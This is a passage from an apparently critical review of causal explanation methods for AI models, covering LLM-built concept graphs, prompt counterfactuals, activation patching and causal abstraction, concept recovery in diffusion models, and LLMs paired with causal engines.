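| Diagnosis | Gemini | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| Diagnosis | gpt-OSS | 67% | 59% | 100% |
| Diagnosis | Qwen | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Film reviews | Gemini | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Film reviews | gpt-OSS | 84% | 78% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Judging responses | Gemini | 79% | 74% | 57.5% |
| Judging responses | gpt-OSS | 83% | 78% | 53% |
| Judging responses | Qwen | 64% | 62% | 64.4% |

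The direct causes did better than the average alternative in all nine cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. They also ranked in the top three far more often than the 12% expected by chance.

However, the comparison of averages favours the graph. If three of five concepts are direct causes, the 27 non-empty sets that lack at least one of them contain only 2.4 concepts on average, so a set of three would usually predict better simply because it has more information. Comparing sets of equal size would be fairer. Even then, good prediction would not establish which way the arrows between concepts run.

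To test stability, the researchers rebuilt the graphs for diagnosis and film reviews as the chains grew longer, and counted the arrows that differed from one stage to the next. The count eventually fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen, while for gpt-OSS it fell but never reached zero. Each graph combined ten runs on random 80% samples by majority vote, keeping any arrow that appeared in at least five runs. A stable graph shows that more texts of the same kind would not change the result, but a false link created by the editing procedure can also be stable.

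The researchers also report that adding the edited texts to the training data improved predictions of most concepts and of the final answers. But they had expanded the test set with the same procedure, so this shows that training on edited texts improves predictions on other edited texts.

### One model in every role

The same model proposes the concepts, labels the texts, writes the edits and decides whether they succeeded. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next, and suggest checks by people or other models.

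Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to change an input so that their own prediction would reverse. The inputs were small tables, such as a person's age and education, so the researchers could query every possible combination and find the smallest change that would work. When asked only for a change that reversed the prediction, the models nearly always succeeded but changed far too much, and found the smallest change only 2.9% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, they found it 14.9% of the time, but most edits were too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

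Results also vary by model. In one experiment in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), 26% of one model's counterfactuals for school mathematics problems led to the intended answer, compared with 84% of another's.

These failures do not carry over directly, because the chains of edits don't have to reverse a prediction and the method relabels every edited text. But they do show that a model can be a poor guide to its own decisions. If a model misapplies the concept of fatigue when it writes an edit, it may make the same mistake when it checks the edit.

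Differences between models are also hard to interpret. For diagnosis, all three models' lists included fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, much like the graph used to create the dataset. The lists diverged for film reviews, where Gemini's included sincerity and focus, while gpt-OSS's included tone and overall quality. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the models reason differently, but they extracted the concepts only once per model and note that batching the texts differently could have produced different concepts. "Overall quality" also comes close to restating the verdict the graph is supposed to explain.

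### Influences outside the list

The rule that the text affects the prediction only through the named concepts is a strong assumption, because the prompts limit which concepts are named. The diagnosis prompts cover only symptoms. If a model diagnosed migraine more often in patients who wrote long or anxious descriptions, the graph could not include length or tone.

In the response-judging task, for example, swapping the order of the two responses changed the model's choice in over 30% of cases. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which stops position from distorting the estimates for other concepts. But position still affects individual choices, and the graphs have no variable for it.

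The accuracy figures also support this. For diagnosis, predictions from the direct causes matched the model's answer only 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Logistic regression may have missed interactions between symptoms, the labels may contain errors, or the model may use information that the concepts leave out. One way to investigate would be to collect texts with identical labels and see how often the model diagnoses them differently.

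A deeper problem is that changing a concept label would not change the model's diagnosis, even though the graph has arrows from concepts to prediction. The model gives the labels and the diagnosis in response to separate prompts, and the diagnosis prompt does not include the labels. The arrows describe the model's reasoning only if the labels accurately measure something inside the model that also produces the diagnosis. Otherwise, the text may be a confounder that affects both the labels and the diagnosis.

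### Which words in a prompt matter?

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ask the narrower question of which parts of a prompt lead the output to have some property, such as toxicity. Answering it doesn't require a graph. They say they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs, but in *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) had already explained open-ended responses by finding small prompt changes that led to a worse or contradictory response.

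Goethals and colleagues pass the language model's output to a separate classifier and treat the two as one system. The main difficulty is that the same prompt can produce a toxic text on one run and a harmless one on the next. They therefore run each prompt many times and combine the results into a score, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic outputs. The user chooses the score and a threshold. An explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the score across the threshold, and no smaller part of the set is enough.

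They illustrate this by giving GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories varied, but their average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average above zero, so the word is an explanation for the negative average. Many of the new stories were still negative, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different explanation, and might not find one.

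The search first replaces each word or sentence with underscores, one at a time, then tries combinations. It stops after finding five explanations or running for 60 seconds.

### Three case studies

The researchers tested two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo 2 1B, on three properties.

In the test of political leaning, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories and looked for words that, when masked, reduced the share of right-leaning stories to 5 in 10 or lower. For one headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, the share was 8 in 10 with both models. Masking "RFK" reduced LLaMA's share to 3 in 10. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's to 0, but masking the word "to" also reduced it to 1 in 10.

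*Toxicity.* The researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and studied those that most often led to toxic output, using a threshold of 5 in 100. LLaMA's highest score was 27, on a prompt where OLMo scored 3.

In the sentiment task, the models continued long story prompts, and the researchers masked whole sentences. In one example, LLaMA's negative-sentiment score fell from 0.96 to 0 when they masked two sentences about the immorality of interfering with dog ownership.

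They then tested on OLMo whether the explanations were useful for other prompts or for rewording.

| Test | Using the explanations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories from new headlines | 49.8% with many of the 20 most implicated words | 38.3% with random headlines |
| Right-leaning stories after rewording those headlines | 31.4% with the 20 words replaced by synonyms | 49.8% with the original wording |
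| Toxic output from new prompts | 3.0% with words from explanations | 2.3% with words from the most toxic prompts |
| Negative sentiment after paraphrasing (originally 0.39) | 0.28 with the implicated sentences paraphrased | 0.31 with random sentences paraphrased |

The political results are the strongest, because words found in one set of headlines predicted the leaning of stories from another. However, the researchers did not replace other words in the same headlines for comparison, so part of the drop to 31.4% could come from rewording in general. The toxicity result is weak because the difference is only 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the reported spread is across 100 prompts per method. In the sentiment test, paraphrasing random sentences produced most of the improvement, though 31.6% of the randomly chosen sentences were also in an explanation.

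Some individual explanations may be accidental. A prompt with a true toxicity rate of 6% would score 5 or lower in about 44% of repeats, even with no word masked. LLaMA scored 6 on a prompt about "the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy", and masking any one of "is", "the", "Bell", "of" or "foreign" reduced the score to 0. Five scores of 0 would be extremely unlikely if the rate were still 6%. The first score may have been high by luck, since the researchers selected the prompts with the highest scores. Alternatively, a blank anywhere in the sentence may change what the model writes, whatever word it replaces. Rerunning the original prompt would test the first possibility, and adding a blank without removing a word would help test the second.

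### What a test from outside can establish

With such controls, a prompt test supports the causal claim that replacing this word with this alternative changes how often the output has the property, for this model, sampling method and classifier. Anyone who can query the model can check the claim without access to its internals. That may be all a company needs to reword a prompt. Goethals and colleagues point out that if the search finds no explanation, the property may be part of the model's default behaviour. The search may also have run out of time.

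The claim is about the classifier as well as the language model. Like the networks that score edited images, the classifier may have learned the wrong cue, such as a news outlet's house style instead of its politics. People could check this by reading a sample of the stories.

Prompt tests cannot determine which internal process produced the behaviour. Two models could give the same diagnosis for every possible text, even if one combines headache and light sensitivity into an intermediate representation of migraine and the other adds up separate evidence from each symptom. No edit to a prompt can distinguish them, so researchers would have to change the activity inside each model and see what happens to the diagnosis.

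## Do interventions inside a generative model yield a single explanation?

A researcher with a copy of a neural network can record every activation (the number each unit outputs) for a given input, replace any of them and recompute everything that follows. The result is an exact counterfactual about the network, whereas no one can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. There is no noise to infer, because the network's weights define its structural equations and the same input always produces the same activations. A language model's randomness enters only afterwards, when it draws each token.

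Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare intervening inside a generative model with having unlimited freedom to record and alter a brain's activity. They argue that a scientist with that freedom would still have to work out what the activity means. The same applies to a network, and more than one interpretation may fit its activations.

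### Copying activity from one run to another

In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a network's activity from one run, the source, into another run, the base. Suppose two small networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. Network A computes a + b in a hidden unit and then adds c, while Network B computes b + c in a hidden unit and then adds a. Both networks give the same answer for every input, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

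We can now run each network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace its hidden value with the one from a run on 10, 20 and 40.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Base run (1, 2, 3) | Hidden 3, output 6 | Hidden 5, output 6 |
| Source run (10, 20, 40) | Hidden 30, output 70 | Hidden 60, output 70 |
| Base run with the source's hidden value | 30 + 3 = 33 | 1 + 60 = 61 |

The outputs now differ because the hidden units hold different sums. But a single patch does not rule out other explanations. In both runs b is twice a, so a unit that held 3 × a would also have had the values 3 and 30. Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs.

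In a language model, researchers usually copy a vector of activations from one layer at one position in the text. In the migraine example, they could copy the activations produced by a description that mentions light sensitivity into the model's run on one that does not, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Matching a network to a simple causal model

A patch shows that the copied activity affects the network's output. To say what the activity represents, researchers propose a simple causal model and check whether the network responds to interventions as the model does. If it always does, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

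Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the question is whether both pairs have the same relation. For "circle, circle, star, star" the answer is yes, because both pairs match. For "circle, square, star, moon" it is also yes, because neither does. A simple causal model has two intermediate variables:

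B₁ = whether the first pair matches

B₂ = whether the second pair matches

answer = whether B₁ and B₂ agree

They also describe a small network that solves the task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The same goes for the second pair, h₃ and h₄. Writing p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

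output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q))

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

In the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so p = 0, q = 1 and the output is 0.01, meaning no. In the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. Copying these two values into the base run makes p = 1. The expression inside the maximum is then 0 − 1.98, so the output is 0, meaning yes.

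The matching change in the simple model sets B₁ to "no match". B₂ is already "no match", so the two agree and the answer is again yes. This kind of matched swap is called an interchange intervention. For a causal abstraction, the same agreement must hold for every matched intervention:

translation of (network after the intervention) = simple model after the matching intervention

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they tend to spread each concept over many units that also carry other concepts. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study could not match this simple model to groups of units in a trained network until it rotated the axes of a layer. The rotation replaces the layer's activations with an equal number of weighted sums of those activations. The researchers swap some of these sums and rotate back.

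Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that the swaps have the effects the simple model predicts. Researchers then report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that high interchange accuracy, or agreement under matched interventions, does not by itself show where in the network each variable lies. It also leaves open which map to use, because according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), more than one can connect the same network to the same simple model.

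### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, the "exactly one" function from the coin example. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

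When each circuit was run on its own, with the rest of the network removed, 85 computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting every unit in those circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

A single unit can have two interpretations. A unit that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we treat both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we treat only 2 as true. Both interpretations describe the unit correctly, and later units may be consistent with either.

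The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "at least one input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings onto units with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

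Larger networks had more explanations. As the size of each hidden layer increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further.

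These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm in different units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so an algorithm can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and source. A richer task would rule out more candidates. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores, so a perfect score doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

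The researchers could not enumerate explanations for a large network, but they did train a network larger than their earlier ones to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit through the earlier layers could continue into each of them.

### When the map does the work

In Méloux's experiments, each explanation had to fit individual units or groups of units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when researchers may use any reversible map, including highly non-linear ones. They proved that such a map can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

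- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable for it and store the value in one coordinate. After someone swaps that coordinate, the map can return activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The interchange accuracy is then perfect, even if the network never computed the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

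The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so the researchers tried to train some. They started with a network with three layers of 16 units that solved the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, the interchange accuracy for two of the three algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables were. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

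The exception was an algorithm that copied the first symbol and then computed the answer in a single step. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the limited size of their maps, because the network did seem to store the symbol.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Ana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models that includes versions saved during training. Only the two largest learned the task.

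Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% even on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect scores at every step, including before training began. Scores from rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They show that a perfect score can come from the map. A researcher who reports a perfect score should also report how flexible the map was and how well it scores on a network with random weights.

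### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues argue that if a weighted sum of activations can recover a piece of information, later layers can easily use it too. But a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol's identity in the direction of its activity and the symbol's position in the size of that activity, and no rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong and conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

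Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that handles English grammar correctly. The unit records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output.

A rotation can make this unit appear to control the verb, as in the following example. Let n be the activity that the model uses to choose the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model produces "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Let g be the activity of the unconnected unit, with −3 for male and 3 for female. Apart from a scaling factor, a 45° rotation replaces n and g with their sum and difference.

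| | n | g | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Base with the source's sum | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping the sum raises n from −1 to 2, so the model outputs "are". Gender has no effect on verbs in this model, but the swap makes it look as if changing a man into a woman makes the verb plural. This happens because the rotation carried information from a unit the model doesn't use into one it does.

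Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in real language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that behaving like the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

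### Testing the explanation on new inputs

Sutter and Minder's team found that their non-linear maps failed one test. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The maps had learned about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

Geiger and colleagues reply that an implementation explains a network's behaviour well only if it generalises, meaning that it helps to predict what the network will do in new situations. They accept that, as the theorem implies, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it in a minimal sense. They compare this with older arguments in philosophy that a loose enough definition would make almost any physical object a computer running almost any program.

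For example, researchers might find a variable in a language model that records whether a price lies between two limits. If the model really uses this variable, it should also use it when the prices are in another currency. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants of a task.

This test is useful but would not catch every false explanation. The unconnected gender unit would respond correctly to new sentences about men and women, so the parasite feature would generalise too. Deleting the unit would show that the model does not use it, because the output would stay the same. In a real model, the unused direction may be harder to isolate, since the same units can also carry information that the model needs.

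### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Two explanations of a network might likewise both be useful for predicting or controlling it. Méloux and colleagues mention an earlier dispute in which critics said that swaps working through normally inactive pathways misrepresent the network's mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

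Whether several explanations are acceptable depends on the claim they are meant to support. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour may need only one intervention that works reliably. A hospital that wants to know whether a model reaches a diagnosis through an internal representation of migraine needs to rule out explanations that don't involve one. If explanations with and without that representation pass every test, the tests do not establish whether the model uses it.

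Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave a single one either. In Méloux's experiments, several explanations remained after the researchers considered simplicity, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test. Researchers could also be cautious and report only what all the remaining explanations have in common, much as a range of counterfactuals can support a yes-or-no answer.

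### Can a model's own features be the real concepts?

In all these experiments, researchers proposed the variables and then looked for them. Another approach learns the variables from a model's activity or its data. The aim is disentanglement, in which each learned feature corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness.

Data alone cannot guarantee this, for the same reason that we could not detect a rotation of a digit's noise from images. If size and brightness are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, so are their sum and difference. A generator could therefore use either pair to produce exactly the same images.

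Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot identify the underlying factors without extra assumptions about the data or the model. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) note in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* that extra information such as time, labels, experimental conditions or control inputs can supply the missing structure.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on text and partly on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. For images, the paper defines "simplest" as a graph with few arrows between concepts.

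Their graph has an unusual direction. In most models with several levels of concepts, "bicycle" would cause wheels and handlebars to appear. Here, the arrangement of the parts determines whether the picture contains a bicycle:

higher-level concept = function of (its lower-level details)

If someone places two wheels and a frame at random and keeps only the results that form a bicycle, one wheel's position helps predict the other's, although neither affects the other. Kong and colleagues argue that this selection explains why parts fit together, without requiring a causal arrow between every pair. A generator creates a picture in the opposite order, starting with the abstract concept and adding detail.

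### The conditions for recovering concepts

They prove that the concepts are identifiable under four main conditions.

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | The picture contains everything about the concepts, so a smooth, reversible function links it to them and some independent noise |
| Smoothness | Small changes in a concept never cause jumps in its probability density |
| Sufficient variability | Changing a higher-level concept changes the distribution of its details in enough different ways |
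| Sparse connections | For each detail, there is a set of higher-level concepts that share that detail and no other |

The sparse connections separate details from one another. If "bicycle" and "wheelbarrow" share only wheels, comparing them isolates the concept of a wheel. But Kong and colleagues point out that if knights and horses always appear together in the data, a model will learn them as one combined concept. Separating them requires some pictures that show one without the other.

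The theorem compares a learned model with the true one. Both must produce the same distribution of images, and no learned concept may have more details feeding into it than the corresponding true concept. Each learned concept then matches exactly one true concept:

learned concept = h(true concept)

Here h is any reversible function, so the scale may differ, and the order of the concepts may differ too. A feature for brightness might run from light to dark instead of dark to light, but it could not also represent size.

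The proof starts at the most abstract level and works down. Each word in an image's description influences a group of visual concepts, and the variation between descriptions reveals those groups. Where the groups overlap in only one concept, that concept is identified. The identified concepts are then used in place of the words to find the next level.

### Concept graphs in image generators

Kong and colleagues applied these ideas to two text-to-image diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. They recorded each model's activity at three stages of denoising: very noisy, partly clear and almost finished. At each stage they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A causal discovery algorithm then inferred causal links between features at different stages.

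In one graph for a picture of a cat, an early feature covers the whole face, a middle one covers the centre of the face, and two late ones cover the eyes and the mouth. To test a feature, the researchers steered it:

new activity = old activity + λ × the feature's direction

The number λ sets the strength of the change. Steering the feature for the whole face altered its structure and the pattern of the fur, while steering the feature for the eyes changed only their shape and colour. Steering could also combine levels, for example by changing a drink with one feature and removing its ice cubes with another.

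They compared the stages by switching off the most active feature at each one, using images generated from 10,000 prompts. The average visual change, measured by LPIPS, was 0.220 at the noisiest stage, 0.020 in the middle and 0.002 near the end. This confirms that early features have broader effects. But researchers had already found that diffusion models settle overall structure before fine detail, so the result would be expected even if the arrows in the graph were wrong.

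Another experiment tested whether the levels help with editing. The table shows how similar the edited pictures are to the originals, as measured by a model that compares images. Higher scores mean the edit preserved more of the original.

| Edit | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sparse features without levels | Sparse features with levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tabby pattern to a cat | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
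| Add mountains to a landscape | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Replace a rock with a tree stump | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

All three methods followed the text of the edit about equally well. The comparison is evidence that making a change at the right stage preserves more of the image, but like the spread of the features' effects, it does not test the individual arrows.

The researchers also steered the model away from nudity. On a set of prompts designed to defeat safety measures, this lowered a nudity detector's score from 98.70 to 0.66, and the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. In the paper's own figures, one other method has a lower average on the Ring-A-Bell prompts (0.70 against 1.05) and several have lower scores on UnlearnDiffAtk, although the paper claims the best results on every benchmark. The method is still clearly useful for control.

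### Do real image generators meet the conditions?

Successful steering shows that a feature affects the images the generator produces. It cannot confirm the theorem's claim that the feature corresponds to one of the factors behind the training images, because a direction that combines fur colour with ear shape could also produce a convincing edit.

Some of the conditions look doubtful for ordinary photographs. A picture of a car from the front doesn't show its rear wheels, so it may not contain everything about the concepts. Many objects usually appear together, and nobody has the complete list of true visual concepts needed to check whether each detail has its own set of higher-level concepts.

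The theorem and the experiments also use different kinds of sparsity. The theorem limits how many details feed into each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once. That number can be small even if every feature has arrows to hundreds of others. Kong and colleagues describe their procedure as an approximation of the theorem's condition.

The strength of the limit also matters. Relaxing it made the graph for the cat too dense to interpret, while making it very strict removed too much of the graph to account for the face. The paper recommends a balance between the two. But the theorem's limit depends on the true graph, which is unknown. In practice, someone has to choose the setting that gives the most sensible graph, which favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

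Kong and colleagues say their guarantees depend on standard assumptions, and they leave most violations of those assumptions to future work. A more direct test of the graph would be to steer one feature and measure whether only the features connected to it change. The graphs that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built by prompting cannot be tested this way because they contain no internal features to steer.

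### Adding coordinates to a frozen video model

Sandilya and colleagues also start with a pretrained diffusion model, but they study videos of moving systems instead of single pictures. They leave the diffusion model frozen and train a small additional map that turns its internal representation of each frame into a short list of numbers. The aim is for each number to match one variable of the physical system, such as a falling object's height or speed:

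physical state → diffusion model's representation → learned coordinates

These methods get their extra information from time and from recorded inputs, such as the commands sent to a robot. They train the map by comparing frames recorded under similar and different conditions. The map can separate the variables if the conditions change each variable's behaviour in enough different ways.

The theorem also requires the diffusion model's representation to retain all information about the physical state. Random influences on the different variables must be independent of each other, given the current state and inputs. If all the conditions hold, the learned coordinates match the true variables, again apart from their order and scale.

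With the right coordinates, researchers can recover a causal graph over time by checking which current values affect each later value. For an object falling without air resistance, the next height depends on the current height and speed, but the rate of change of the next speed with respect to the current height is zero. The graph therefore has no arrow from height to speed.

The experiments used simulated physical and robotic systems whose true variables and graphs were known. Two versions of the method recovered groups of variables almost perfectly, and the graph for a falling body was exactly right. For a two-legged robot, a model fitted to the learned coordinates predicted the direction and timing of the robot's responses to new disturbances in its commands.

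This is stronger evidence of correct recovery than Kong and colleagues could obtain for photographs, because the result could be checked against a true answer. But it does not establish the theorem's full claim, since recovering a group of variables does not mean separating each one. Sandilya and colleagues acknowledge that the method may recover mixtures or groups when its conditions hold only approximately.

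The recovered graph also describes the falling body or the robot, not the diffusion model's own computation. The added map may itself separate the physical coordinates, as with the non-linear maps that aligned an algorithm with random networks. Sandilya and colleagues claim only that diffusion models' representations can support such coordinates, not that these models are especially good at representing physical states. To find out whether the generator uses speed, a researcher would have to change the speed coordinate inside the model and check whether the object in the generated video moves faster.

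## Does a separate causal model make a language model's answers explainable?

Researchers who look inside a language model may find several explanations that fit equally well. Some companies propose to avoid this problem by moving the causal reasoning into a separate program that people can inspect. The language model then only takes in the question and reports the answer.

### What the companies claim

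*Causal AI & Generative AI Better Together*, by the software company causaLens, argues that businesses cannot trust generative AI alone with decisions. It proposes giving the language model causal tools so that its answers are "grounded in cause-and-effect reality". The language model lets people use these tools in ordinary words. It also suggests which variables affect which others, and people accept or reject its suggestions.

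The World Economic Forum's *Causal AI* makes the same case and compares the combination to fast, intuitive thinking backed by slow, logical thinking. The article is listed on the forum's author page for Darko Matovski, co-founder and chief executive of causaLens, which calls itself a "$50M venture-backed scaleup" on its conference page about him. The analyst firm theCUBE Research also writes that causal reasoning makes AI more trustworthy, explainable and auditable, and it quotes the chief executive of Causify.ai, a company in the same business as causaLens.

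The brochure and the Forum article report no tests of the claim. Both correctly describe a causal graph as easier to read than a neural network, but the final answer also depends on where the graph came from and on whether the language model reports the result correctly.

### One question, step by step

The Forum article uses the example of a retail executive who asks how a price change would affect sales. Suppose the retailer sells electric fans and has 100 weeks of records.

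| | Weeks at the high price | Average sales | Weeks at the low price | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 30 | 140 | 10 | 160 |
| Rest of the year | 10 | 80 | 50 | 100 |

The executive asks, "Would charging the high price all year reduce our sales?" The language model turns this into a request with price as the cause and weekly sales as the outcome. It proposes a graph with arrows from season to price, from season to sales and from price to sales. In this graph the season is a confounder, so the causal engine compares sales at different prices within each season. Weekly sales are 20 lower at the high price, both in summer and in the rest of the year. The language model's answer is that the high price reduces sales by about 20 a week.

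If the language model leaves the season out of the graph, the engine compares all high-price weeks with all low-price weeks. Average sales are 125 in the first group and 110 in the second, so the engine estimates that the high price adds 15 sales. The language model's explanation might then be that customers see expensive fans as better made. Anyone can check the engine's arithmetic, which is correct in both cases, but the second answer would lead the retailer to raise prices for a false reason.

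Errors can also occur before the engine runs. *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model* (2024) compared a language model that calls ready-made causal tools with one that writes its own analysis code. The ready-made tools gave much better causal graphs, but both systems made errors mainly because they misinterpreted the problem, which led them to pass the wrong settings or misuse a tool. In the fan example, a language model that took "sales" to mean revenue would get a correct answer to a different question. The executive could spot this in the request sent to the engine, if the system displayed it, but not in a fluent final paragraph.

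### Remembering a cause or working one out

The retailer might not know all the causes of its sales, so a language model that can suggest them would be useful. The best-known evidence that language models can do this is in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023). Given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, GPT-4 correctly identified which one affects the other in up to 97% of cases on a standard benchmark, better than algorithms that analyse the variables' data. The researchers also found signs that the models had memorised part of the benchmark.

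In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that answering causal questions correctly does not show that a language model reasons causally. Many books and web pages state that higher altitude causes lower temperatures. A language model can learn to repeat this from correlations between words, without any model of how air cools.

The two papers are compatible. For well-known relationships, a language model may need only remembered facts to propose a causal graph, much as a person can look up a cause in a textbook. Memory is less useful for a particular company's prices, because perhaps nobody has written down what affects them. It can also be wrong for an unusual case.

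*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) separates recall from inference by giving models stories in which events do not have their usual effects. For example, a story might describe a town with heated pavements that switch on when it rains, so that rain leaves them drier than before. A model that relies on memory would still answer that the rain made them wet. The models often ignored the story when its causes conflicted with their stored knowledge. They also did worse on longer stories with more events.

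Asking the models to write out the story's whole causal graph largely solved both problems. But most of the benefit disappeared when they were prompted to use the graph alongside the story. This is a good reason to pass the graph to a separate engine, which has no built-in assumptions about rain and cannot go back to the story.

Writing out a graph is still different from discovering one in data. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) argues that more data, larger models and better prompts will not overcome language models' difficulty with discovery. Its theorem concerns graphs that imply slightly different statistics, for instance because one has an extra, very weak arrow. To tell such graphs apart, a language model's internal representations would have to grow without limit, which violates the conditions under which its training methods are known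 to work.

The paper's alternative is to ask the language model only narrow questions, such as "Would store visits change if someone set the price to £40?" An external program uses each answer to update the probability of every candidate graph. Suppose two graphs start out equally likely and disagree on this question, and the language model answers such questions correctly 80% of the time. One answer raises the favoured graph's probability to 80%. Three answers favouring the same graph would raise it to 98.5%, provided they answer different questions and their errors are independent.

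People can trace how the system chose its graph by reading the questions, answers and probabilities. However, nobody has changed the price and observed the result. The answers come from a language model whose training has finished. If it learned something false about pricing, that error may make several of its answers wrong, and the program will then assign a high probability to the wrong graph.

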